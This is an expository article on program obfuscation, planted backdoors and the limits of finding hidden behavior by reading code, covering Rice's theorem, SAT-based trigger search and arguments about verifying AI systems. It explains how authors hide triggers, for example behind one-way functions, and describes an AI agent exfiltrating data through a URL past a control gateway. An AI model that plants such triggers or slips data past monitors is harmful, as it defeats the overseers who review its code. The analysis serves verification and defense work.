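# Program obfuscation and the limits of finding hidden behavior by reading code

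## What a reviewer with the full source is asked to decide

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it behaves exactly as before but is hard to understand. Software companies use it to keep competitors from copying their methods, and malware writers use it to keep analysts from seeing what their code does. Cryptographers and complexity theorists (who study how much time and memory problems require) study mathematically how much anyone can learn about a program by reading it.

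Whenever one party has to trust a program that another wrote, a reviewer must decide whether the program does only what it should. Such a review is needed when a company buys software, a maintainer accepts a patch from a stranger, or a developer takes code from an AI system. The reviewer may be a person or an analysis tool. Even with the complete source code, the reviewer may miss planted behavior, meaning behavior the author added on purpose that appears only under conditions the author chose.

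Real backdoors tend to be crude. Thomas and Francillon analyze eleven of them in *Backdoors*. A D-Link router skipped the login for its configuration page whenever the browser identified itself with a particular string, which contains "joel backdoor" spelled backwards. A Tenda router ran any correctly formatted command sent to a certain network port. Even so, Thomas and Francillon report that analysts found the vast majority of known backdoors through laborious manual work, with little help from automated tools.

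### One program, three questions

One example is a program that authorizes payments. Each request contains the account's balance, the amount, and a 128-bit reference field that the merchant's system fills in. The program should approve the request if the balance covers the amount and refuse it otherwise. Its author has added one line that approves the payment, whatever the amount, if the reference field equals a secret value k. The program handles every other request correctly.

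The value k is the trigger, the part of the input on which the program departs from its expected behavior. The payload is what the program does when it meets the trigger, here the approval of a payment that the account cannot cover. (Thomas and Francillon use "trigger" for the check in the code, rather than for the value that passes it.)

A reviewer might ask whether the program ever does one particular bad thing, such as approving a payment larger than the balance. This is the most modest question to ask, because it requires a description of only that harm, not a full account of correct behavior. The answer also covers only that harm. Suppose the author had chosen a different payload, so that when the program encountered k, it properly refused the payment and then sent the customer's account number to an outside server. A reviewer who had asked only about overdrafts would clear the program,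 because it would never overdraw an account.

A broader question is whether the program differs from its specification on any input. That covers payloads nobody thought of, provided the specification rules out extra behavior. Course slides from the University of Waterloo give the example of a program that correctly displays a list of filenames, then posts the list to a public web site or deletes the files. The slides recommend that programmers treat "and nothing else" as an unwritten last clause of every specification for security-relevant code, and raise the question of how anyone would test for it. A "yes" may also mean very little, because large programs depart from their specifications in many places through ordinary mistakes, and most of those departures harm nobody.

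So the reviewer usually also wants to know whether the author put the difference there on purpose. Security researchers have long sorted flaws this way. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, documented 50 actual flaws. Their scheme, which *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* summarizes, classifies flaws partly by whether they were introduced inadvertently or intentionally, and if intentionally, whether with malice or as a side effect of a deliberate design choice. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, defines a backdoor as a mechanism that meets three tests, which concern intent, consent and access.

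Intent is a fact about the author that the program does not contain. Suppose two programmers submit identical files with the same flaw, one by mistake and the other planning to exploit it. Any procedure the reviewer applies to the file gives the same verdict both times (or, if the procedure uses randomness, the same odds of each verdict), so it cannot be reliably right about both, however good the program analysis. The function the program computes, meaning the table of which requests it approves, is an even poorer guide to intent than the file, since it leaves out the names, comments and structure from which a reader might guess at a purpose.

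The file can still contain evidence of intent, since nobody writes a comparison with a 128-bit constant by accident. Thomas and Francillon class a backdoor as intentional whenever the code contains an explicit path from the check to the payload. Deniable backdoors are harder to classify because the path runs through what looks like a bug. Thomas and Francillon describe a version of the web server Nginx that two other researchers modified in this way. Two variables that the code never initializes pick up values that an earlier function left in memory, and an attacker can control those values, and so reach the payload, by sending a suitably malformed web request. They conclude that such a backdoor is indistinguishable from an accidental vulnerability on purely technical grounds. The evidence that can help a reviewer decide is mostly outside the running program, such as version-control logs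 that show who added the lines and when, or a change between releases that has no legitimate reason. Thomas and Francillon concede that this kind of evidence rests on human intuition and does not prove anything about intent.

Even their clear category seems a little less than clear, because an explicit check shows that somebody wrote it knowingly, but not why. Manufacturers often explain such code as leftover debugging functions or as a way to update settings without a login, and sometimes that may be true. The theorems of computability and cryptography therefore bear on whether a program does a named harm and whether it departs from its specification. Once a reviewer has found a departure, determining its purpose requires investigating the people behind it.

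### Why running the program is not enough

The obvious way to look for a departure is to run the program. A reviewer who can only do this has query access, meaning they choose requests, submit them and see which ones the program approves. A reviewer with source access has the program's full source code and can also run it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the founding theoretical study of the subject, uses the term "oracle access" for query access. Other writers call query access "black-box access" and source access "white-box access".

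If the reviewer tests the payment program with a billion random reference fields a second for a year, that makes about 3 × 10^16 tests, or 2^55. The field has 2^128 possible values and only one is the trigger, so the chance of hitting it is about 2^55 / 2^128 = 2^-73, or one in 10^22. A million machines testing at that rate would raise the chance to 2^-53. Choosing the tests more cleverly does not help either, as long as the author picked k at random, because each failed guess rules out only that value.

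The time needed to test every possible trigger depends on the trigger's length. At a billion tests a second, the reviewer would exhaust a 32-bit field in about four seconds and a 64-bit field in just under six hundred years. The author chooses the length, and adding a bit takes almost no effort but doubles the reviewer's work.

If a program passes 3 × 10^16 random tests without a failure, a reviewer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about one request in 10^16. That is an excellent result for accidental faults, but a low failure rate is reassuring only when nobody is choosing the inputs. The planted line affects at most one request in 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38), and the person who knows k can send that request at will.

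Some testing tools do much better than this. They track which branches of the code the tests have never reached and choose inputs to reach them, so they would soon flag the branch that compares the reference field with k. But these tools look inside the program, which is already a use of source access. The reviewer is left with reading the code, and there is a precise theory of how much reading the code can reveal.

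### The terms of the theory

A semantic property of a program, such as "approves some payment larger than the balance", depends only on the function that the program computes. A syntactic property, such as "contains a comparison with a 128-bit constant", depends on how the author wrote the program. Syntactic properties are often easy to check, but an author who knows that a reviewer is using one as a substitute for the semantic property that matters can get around the check. To avoid the 128-bit comparison, the payment program could compare the two halves of the field separately, or subtract k and test for zero, and it would still compute the same function.

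Much of the theory deals with circuits, which are programs of fixed input length written as networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, so they always halt. The planted line adds at most 256 gates to a circuit that may have millions. Testing whether 128 bits match k takes at most 128 NOT gates and 127 AND gates, and one OR gate joins the result to the honest program's output.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Theorists call such an algorithm efficient. Unless they state otherwise, the reviewer in their theorems is a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the program and may make random choices. Trying every value of an n-bit field takes 2^n steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n.

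The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Deciding whether a circuit approves a particular request is in P, because the reviewer only has to evaluate each gate. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an efficient algorithm can check. Deciding whether a circuit approves any payment larger than the balance is in NP, because a single such request is a proof that anyone can check by running the circuit on it. Finding that request may be much harder. The general form of this problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given circuit outputs 1 on at least one input. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

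Nearly all specialists believe that no such algorithm exists, that is, that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability in which each condition involves three on-or-off variables. The algorithms would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, treats the refutation as established. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* is more cautious and describes an independent examination still in progress. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Czech news report, the proof-checking software Lean has verified a slightly weaker form of OpenAI's bound, still strong enough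 to refute the hypothesis.

The 3-SAT results change little for a reviewer in the short term. As Eurasia Review points out, an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be too slow to use. A hypothetical running time of 2 to the power √n, which is not the announced bound, would still mean 2^100 steps for a formula with 10,000 variables. One expert, the complexity theorist Aaronson, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95% after the results, then raised it to 96% when both companies released proofs of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

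Cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances and that someone can generate together with their answers, which is more than P ≠ NP guarantees. The basic example is a one-way function. It is easy to compute, but given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that output, except with tiny probability. With such a function f, whoever writes the payment program can store f(k) instead of k, and have the program apply f to the reference field and compare the result with f(k). A reader of the source can see the check but cannot work out what value passes it.

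A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from random. Suppose the payment program contains a 256-bit constant. The author may have chosen it at random or stretched it from a 128-bit seed. At most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible constants, a tiny fraction, can come from a seed, but an efficient reader can't tell whether this one did.

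"Tiny probability" also has an exact meaning. Let the reference field have n bits instead of 128. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c. The chance of guessing the trigger is 2^-n, which is negligible and remains so after any polynomial number of guesses. Two ways of producing an object are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm that is given one such object, the probability of answering "yes" differs by only a negligible amount between the two ways.

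The honest payment program and the version with a random k are computationally indistinguishable to an efficient reviewer with query access, by the guessing argument above. A reviewer with source access can easily tell them apart, at least when the author writes the check plainly. To hide the trigger, the author has to write the program so that having the source helps the reviewer no more than running the program does.

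### Where a limit on the reviewer can come from

When programs have no bound on their running time, no algorithm can correctly answer a question such as "does this program ever approve an overdraft?" for all of them. This limit follows from Rice's theorem and does not depend on the speed of computers or on any unproved assumption. It does not apply to the payment program in circuit form, because a reviewer with unlimited time could try every request.

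For circuits, the obstacle is time. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the overdraft in every circuit that has one. This is a worst-case result, so almost all the cases a reviewer meets could still be easy. The payment program with its plain comparison is an easy case, and so are most of the backdoors that Thomas and Francillon collected.

An adversarial author who knows the reviewer's methods can choose a program that is hard to analyze, and can use cryptographic tools to produce such programs on demand while keeping the trigger for the hidden behavior. Barak and colleagues note that Rice's theorem and the hardness of satisfiability seem to imply that the only useful thing one can do with a program is run it. They call that inference highly speculative, and their main result refutes it as a general rule by showing that some programs contain secrets that anyone with any version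 of the source can recover. An author with something to hide therefore has to find programs for which the inference does hold.

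## Rice's theorem: no procedure judges the behavior of every program

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, published a theorem that he had proved in his doctoral thesis two years earlier. It concerns programs in a general-purpose language, with no limit on how long they run or how much memory they use. Call a semantic property non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one program lacks it. In its modern form, Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and always answer, correctly and in finite time, whether the program has the property. (The original version deals with the set of numbers a program produces, rather than the function it computes.)

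Approving some payment larger than the balance is a non-trivial semantic property, and so is computing the same function as the specification. The theorem therefore applies to both questions a reviewer might ask about the payment program's behavior.

### The proof

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. Suppose an algorithm called Halts did. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses Halts to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. If Halts reports that p stops, G loops forever; otherwise, G stops. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts reports, so Halts is wrong about G and cannot exist.

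Now take any machine M and any input w, and write this payment program:

```
on any request:
    simulate machine M on input w until it stops
    approve the request, whatever the balance
```

The program is quick to write, and nobody has to run it. If M stops on w, the program approves every request, including overdrafts. Otherwise, it never gets past its first line and approves nothing. So a procedure that could tell whether any given program ever approves an overdraft could also tell whether M stops on w, which would solve the halting problem.

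The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property. Suppose a silent program, which never stops on any input, lacks the property. Because the property is non-trivial, some program B has it. The program "simulate M on w, then run B" computes the same function as B if M stops on w, and the same function as the silent program if M does not, so it has the property exactly when M stops on w. If the silent program has the property instead, we use a B that lacks it, and the combined program has the property exactly when M does not stop on w.

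A reviewer might reply that a payment program that can hang is unacceptable anyway, and accept only programs that answer every request. This does not help as long as requests can be arbitrarily long:

```
on a request with reference number n:
    simulate M on w for n steps
    if M has stopped by then, approve the request
    otherwise, approve it only if the balance covers it
```

This program always returns an answer. It approves an overdraft for some n exactly when M stops on w, because a larger n gives the simulation more time. Rice proved the corresponding result for functions defined on every input and extended it to the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computable using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. To escape the theorem, a reviewer also needs a limit on input size, such as the 128 bits of the original reference field.

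### A virus that calls its own detector

The theory reached computer security in the 1980s through the study of viruses. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can change other programs so that they contain a copy of it, which may differ from the original. The earlier *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) supposes that a procedure D can examine any program and correctly decide whether it is a virus. Cohen then writes a program called contradictory-virus, which runs D on its own code and infects other files only if D returns "not a virus". D is therefore wrong in either case, because the program infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus and spreads if D does not.

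A program can refer to its own text by reading its own file. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees the same ability in every general-purpose language, even without a file to read. The attacker needs a copy of the detector, or at least a way to call it, and must write a different contradictory virus for each detector.

The same trick defeats any procedure for deciding whether two programs are equivalent. Cohen describes two programs that differ in only one line. Each runs the procedure on the pair. If the result is "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If the result is "different", neither prints anything. Either result is wrong, so no procedure can check every program against a trusted reference version.

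Cohen also argues that watching what a program does is no better than reading it. Under his definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. Whether it does so depends on its input, so he concludes that detecting the behavior requires judging the input. This argument is weaker than his argument about reading, because a monitor can detect an infection as it happens without having predicted it.

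Cohen still sees a use for detection. He points out that for any particular virus, there is a detection scheme that can catch it. His example virus marks infected files with the first line 1234567, so a scanner can block files that begin that way from running, until the attacker changes the marker to 123456. He suggests settling for imprecise detection, which would miss some viruses and flag some harmless programs. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) similarly concludes that people should redefine the problem and aim for methods that work well in practice.

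### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

Rice's theorem does not distinguish "yes" answers from "no" answers, but the difference matters for a rule of the form "never do X", because a reviewer can confirm any violation by running the program. To cover all inputs, the reviewer runs the program on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. If the program does X on any input, this search eventually finds it. The input and the number of steps then form a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

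Compliance has no such system of certificates. Suppose every safe program had at least one valid certificate and no unsafe program had any. Given M and w, we could write the first payment program above, then run M on w while trying every possible string as a certificate of the program's safety. If M stops, we see it stop. If M never stops, the program is safe, so we eventually find a valid certificate. One of the two must happen, so this procedure would solve the halting problem.

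For a reviewer worried about planted behavior, this means the theorem mostly limits the ability to clear honest programs. A backdoor is only useful if its author can trigger it, so a certificate of the violation always exists, and the reviewer's difficulty is finding it. In the payment program, the certificate is a request containing k.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, extends the analysis to two other kinds of rule, for which certificates can confirm neither every violation nor all compliance. The paper is a single-author preprint, and by its own account most of its ingredients are classical. What it adds is mainly the way it organizes them around a reviewer who must back each verdict with a certificate. The main results are:

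| Rule | Meaning | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can certificates confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The program never performs a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | What the program publishes is the same for both values of a secret bit | No | No |
| Response | The program eventually answers every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | | Yes | Yes, but at a cost of about T steps |

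No procedure can confirm every leak. Consider a program that publishes 0 and stops if the secret bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it simulates M on w and publishes 0 only if M stops. The two outputs differ, and so leak the secret, exactly when M never stops. Certifying the leak would therefore certify that M runs forever, and no system can do that for every M that does. Safety can't always be confirmed either, because a program that simulates M on w and then publishes the secret keeps it safe exactly when M never stops.

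The response rule fails in a similar way. Suppose one program simulates M and answers requests only after M stops. It leaves every request unanswered exactly when M never stops. Suppose another program simulates M for n steps on request n and hangs if M stops within those steps. It answers every request exactly when M never stops.

These negative results depend on how the rules define what an observer can see. In Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule, the observer sees which values the program publishes but not when, and cannot tell a program that has stopped from one that is still working. The response rule has no deadline. If it required an answer to every request within ten million steps, a single late answer would prove a violation. More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can confirm every case of compliance with a rule about visible behavior only if a finite record of what the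 program did is always enough to establish compliance. "Calls the audit function on a given input" meets this condition, but "never opens the safe" does not. Whoever writes the rules can sometimes choose rules that certificates can confirm.

A safe program can be hard to prove safe even when it is short and easy to read. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has remained unproven since the eighteenth century. The conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so Pérez-Acle's tests, which ran for up to a million steps, found nothing. The same tests did catch, at step 1,001, a control program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million.

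Cohen's trick gives another safe program that a certificate system can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the system never certifies an unsafe program, it can't certify this one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only a constant amount longer than the system's certificate checker. Pérez-Acle built it for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra code was 938 to 949 characters long.

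The last paragraph proved this program safe by using the fact that the certificate system is sound, which the system itself can't use. A reviewer could add the program to the approved list, but the enlarged system would then miss a different safe program. Every sound system leaves out some safe programs, but that doesn't mean one safe program is left out by all of them.

### What a time limit buys

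Many real systems limit how long a program may run. To find out whether a program performs a forbidden operation in its first T steps on a given input, the reviewer can run it for T steps and check. Every rule in the table becomes decidable when it is restricted to a given input and a fixed number of steps.

Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can get the answer by reading the code much faster than by running the program. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden operation only if the checker clears it. If the checker answers well before step T, the program still has time to make the answer wrong, so a checker that is always right must use roughly the whole budget of T steps. The hostile program can be tiny, since writing down the number T takes only about log T bits. This argument adapts the classical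 proof that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

Pérez-Acle also ran the construction against eight checkers, at eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole budget took T + 1 steps and was right at all eight budgets. The other seven included one that simulated half the budget, one that searched the text for the forbidden operation and one that tossed a coin. All seven were wrong about their own hostile programs at every budget. The theorem predicts this, so the result mainly confirms that someone can build these programs.

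The result applies only to checkers that must give a correct verdict on every program. It also concerns a single run. A reviewer who simulates the payment program on one request does not learn how it handles the other 2^128 − 1 values of the reference field.

### How often random programs cause trouble

A worst case can be very rare, so Pérez-Acle also tested programs that nobody had designed to deceive. The simulation generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. They ran on a simple machine that can copy, increment and decrement numbers, jump, publish a value, perform the forbidden operation or return. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and classified it as safe if nothing bad had happened.

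Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and their median first violation came between steps 2 and 6 at every program length. With 8 steps of testing, the test missed none of the unsafe 4-instruction programs but 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction ones. For the 24-instruction programs, that share fell to 2.9% at 16 steps and 0.2% at 32. At 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs in the entire sample, and from 128 steps on it missed none.

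For confidentiality, by contrast, longer tests stopped helping. From 64 steps on, the test wrongly flagged between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the test's length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that every one came from a program that publishes the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds. Wherever the test stops, one sequence is longer than the other, so the program appears to leak the secret.

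Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". The safety figures support this, though they may make the test look somewhat more accurate than it is. The simulation could determine whether a program was safe only if the program halted, repeated itself or met some other condition that settles the question. The error counts leave out the unresolved programs, which are the most likely to be hard. As Pérez-Acle accepts, random strings of 24 instructions also have little in common with software that people or AI systems write on purpose. The simulation shows that hard cases rarely arise by chance, but it did not measure how often someone will write one deliberately.

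### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it does not identify any program whose behavior nobody can determine. For a yes-or-no question about one program, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct procedure, though knowing this doesn't help find out which. Rice noted in the original paper that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". A reviewer who can explain why a particular payment program never overdraws an account has found such a method, which the theorem allows.

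The theorem also applies only to checkers that always give an answer. A checker that may reply "unknown" can be right whenever it gives a verdict, and Pérez-Acle proves that such a checker can be guaranteed to admit every program on a suitably chosen list while admitting nothing forbidden. Randomness does not help, because a randomized checker that was right at least two-thirds of the time on each program could be turned into a deterministic one that was always right, which the theorem rules out.

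Finally, the theorem does not apply to programs with bounded resources, such as the payment program in circuit form.

### Applying the theorem to AI systems

Several authors have used these results to argue that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether a program R will harm humans, given a description D of the state of the world. They then write a program that runs an arbitrary machine T on an input I and afterwards executes a routine for harming humans. To judge this program, Harm would have to work out whether T halts on I, which no procedure can do in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

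So far this is the same argument as for the payment program, with a more harmful payload, and it is correct about arbitrary programs. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any machine on any input, and that its language must contain at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no strategy for containing such a program is computable.

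The assumption is probably too weak to establish undecidability for one particular system. An ordinary Python interpreter with unlimited memory can simulate any machine. Undecidability would follow only if the system would really carry out instructions like "run T on I, then harm humans". A program that simulates whatever it is given, but has no path from the simulation to the harmful operation, satisfies the assumption and is obviously safe. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss restricted programs because, they argue, a machine for solving problems like epidemics or climate change could not work within the limits of current verification methods. That might be true, but it is a judgment about engineering and does not follow from computability theory.

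In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that nobody has to deploy an arbitrary program. They model alignment as a "judge" function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model will always satisfy the judge. But developers could start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, which would still allow infinitely many systems. They could also build the judge into the system, so that the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default.

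They also propose building systems that always halt. They claim that if halting is decidable for a system, its other non-trivial properties are decidable too. This is too strong as stated, because the second payment program above always halts and is still undecidable. Their worked example avoids the problem by also fixing the input length at L bits, so that a reviewer can check all 2^L inputs. They acknowledge that this is usually intractable. Even a small language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs. The built-in judge takes less computation because it examines only the outputs that occur, but somebody has to be able to write it, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty.

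Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that limiting systems to finite ones does not solve the verification problem. He concedes that a reviewer can in principle check any one fixed finite system, though in the worst case this is intractable. But he argues that a general AI system will modify itself, so a guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration it might turn into. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950), no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so none can certify every true safety statement of this kind. He also shows that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary self-modifying system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification.

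Both mathematical results are about arbitrary systems, and the argument assumes that developers must approve all future versions in advance. They could instead check each new version before switching it on. If the hardware stays the same, every future version has to fit on it, so the guarantee needs to cover only a finite number of configurations. The argument is more convincing for a system that can acquire new hardware and replace itself without permission. But Gumbau Mezquita includes open-ended self-modification in his definition of general AI, so the conclusion that general AI is unverifiable follows largely from that definition.

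*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) also starts from Rice's theorem, and proposes a way to control AI agents that act through software tools. McCann, who works at the company Mashin, states the premise that the programs under review must be written in a language that can express any computation. He suggests that programs submit a structured description of each action to a gateway, which decides whether to carry it out, instead of acting directly. The gateway then only has to check a piece of data, which is easier than predicting what a program will do.

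This avoids the theorem but changes the question. In McCann's example, an agent retrieves sensitive data from a database, encodes it in a web address and sends it out through a browsing tool. His gateway would receive the request to open the address, but to detect the data in it, the gateway would need information about how the program computed the address, which is the confidentiality problem again. The gateway could use a cruder rule, such as no browsing after a sensitive query, but this would also block some legitimate work.

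### Whether a deployed system is an unbounded program

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the undecidability results in support of a pessimistic view, but describes the limits on verification as general worst-case results that do not make every restricted system hard to verify. One of these results, by Agarwal (2026), shows that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, which do a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, and undecidable for architectures that can express any computation. The difficulty of verifying the systems people use therefore depends largely on which description fits them.

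A language model producing one token from a fixed-length input is a finite program, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. The case is less clear for an agent, which calls the model repeatedly, stores notes, and writes and runs code. Melo and colleagues point out that putting a model that always halts inside such a loop can produce a system that is not guaranteed to halt. They recommend a counter that forces the loop to end. Commercial agents generally have a similar limit already, because computing time costs money.

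A machine with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states, so a program that runs for more steps than that without new input must be repeating itself. Whether a program ever performs a forbidden operation is therefore decidable for any physical computer with a fixed memory, but deciding it can take impractically long. One kilobyte of memory already has about 10^2,466 states, and Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of state must take a number of steps proportional to 2^m on some of them.

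The behavior of a deployed AI system is therefore not undecidable in the theorem's sense, although a perfect checker for all such systems would be just as unavailable in practice. The theorem applies better to the code that AI systems write, since most of it is in languages like Python that set no limit on running time. But a reviewer of that code can easily reject programs like those in the proofs. If a payment program begins by simulating an unexplained machine or testing Goldbach's conjecture, the reviewer can send it back without deciding whether it is safe.

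## Finite programs: how hard it is to find a trigger, and whether the code helps

Finding a trigger in a circuit is decidable, but it can take too long. A reviewer with the source can often do much better than trying all 2^128 reference fields. But there are strong reasons to think that no method does much better on every circuit, and nobody knows in general how much the source helps.

### Finding a trigger as satisfiability

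Suppose the reviewer has a trusted reference circuit. They can feed the same request to it and to the circuit under review, then join the two outputs with an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ. Chip designers call the combined circuit a miter. It outputs 1 on exactly the requests that the two circuits treat differently, so looking for a trigger means looking for an input that satisfies the miter. If no input does, the two circuits compute the same function.

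A small version of the payment program has four input bits. The bit c is 1 if the balance covers the amount, and r1, r2 and r3 form a three-bit reference field. The author has chosen 101 as the trigger.

```
reference:  c
submitted:  c OR (r1 AND (NOT r2) AND r3)
miter:      reference XOR submitted
```

If c is 1, both circuits approve and the miter outputs 0. That leaves the eight requests with c = 0:

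| r1 r2 r3 | Reference | Submitted | Miter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a 128-bit field, the same table would have 2^128 rows and still only one 1 in the last column.

In this example, the reviewer can find the trigger without the table. The miter outputs 1 only if c is 0, because both circuits approve when c is 1. The submitted circuit must then approve through its second part, an AND, so r1 must be 1, r2 0 and r3 1. If the program compares a 128-bit field with k in the same plain way, the reviewer can use this reasoning to recover k in 128 steps.

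Finding a trigger is hard because the author could replace the comparison with any circuit C that reads the reference field. Suppose the submitted program approves a request if c = 1 or C outputs 1. This program differs from the reference exactly when C outputs 1 on some input. A method that found the trigger in every such program would therefore solve satisfiability for every circuit, so finding triggers is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

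Proving that a program has no trigger is hard in a slightly different way from finding one. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and checking that two circuits always agree is one of the hardest of them. A trigger is a short proof that a circuit misbehaves, but no comparably short proof is known in general for a circuit without one. Most specialists believe that NP and coNP are different, and if so, every proof system leaves some harmless circuits without a proof of polynomial length. A complete table of outputs can always show whether a circuit is harmless, but it has 2^n rows for n input bits. Rice's theorem rules out any such general method for unbounded programs.

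If P equals NP, it is easy to check whether a trigger exists and to find it. The reviewer first asks whether the miter has any satisfying input. If it does, they ask whether it has one that starts with 0. If so, they fix the first bit at 0, and otherwise at 1, then repeat this for each remaining bit. They find k after 128 questions beyond the first. The method works on any circuit, so the author couldn't prevent this by writing the check differently.

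The 3-SAT algorithms announced in autumn 2026 fall far short of this, partly because the standard translation from circuits to formulas introduces a variable for every gate. A payment circuit with four million gates becomes a formula with more than four million variables. Even a running time of 2^√n, where n is the number of variables, would then mean over 2^2000 steps, while trying every possible value of the reference field takes 2^128 attempts.

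### What solvers settle and what defeats them

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and chip designers routinely check circuits against each other. They use SAT solvers, programs that search for satisfying inputs with the kind of reasoning that found 101 above and backtrack when a guess leads to a contradiction. Modern solvers often settle industrial formulas with millions of variables.

Equivalence checkers also use sweeping, which *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes. The checker first runs both circuits on a sample of inputs and notes which internal gates always produced the same values as each other. It then works from the inputs towards the outputs, using a solver to prove or refute each suspected match, and merges the gates it proves equal. Each merger makes the next proof easier, so there may be very little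 left to compare when the checker reaches the outputs.

A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 128 input bits, so testing every pair of numbers would take as long as testing every reference field. *ReVEAL* (2025) presents a method for verifying heavily optimized multipliers, whose structure can be quite different from a textbook design. The method infers which architecture the designer used for each of three stages, picks the matching template from a library of verified designs, and uses a SAT-based checker to compare the template with the circuit. The comparison works well because the two share much of their internal structure, which matters much more than the number of inputs.

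This helps someone reviewing a patch, because the previous version can serve as the reference. (A reviewer who had a complete, up-to-date reference could use it instead of the submission.) The checker almost immediately merges the gates that the patch didn't change. The sample inputs will not include the trigger, so the checker provisionally matches the old output with the new one, and the solver then has to prove or refute that match. If the patch contains a plain comparison with k, the solver refutes the match by producing k.

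A reviewer doesn't have to trust the solver, whether or not it finds a distinguishing input. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), which includes circuit equivalence among its benchmarks, describes checkers that test any such input against the original formula. When the checkers find that none exists, they write a proof in a standard format that a separate program can verify. They don't contradict the worst-case results, because they return "unknown" for circuits they can't handle.

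Cryptographic functions reliably produce that "unknown". Suppose the author stores f(k) instead of k, as in the earlier one-way function example, and f is the standard hash function SHA-256. A SHA-256 circuit has a few hundred thousand gates, which is small by industrial standards. But the previous version has no matching gates, so sweeping cannot remove them, and the solver has to find an input with a given SHA-256 output.

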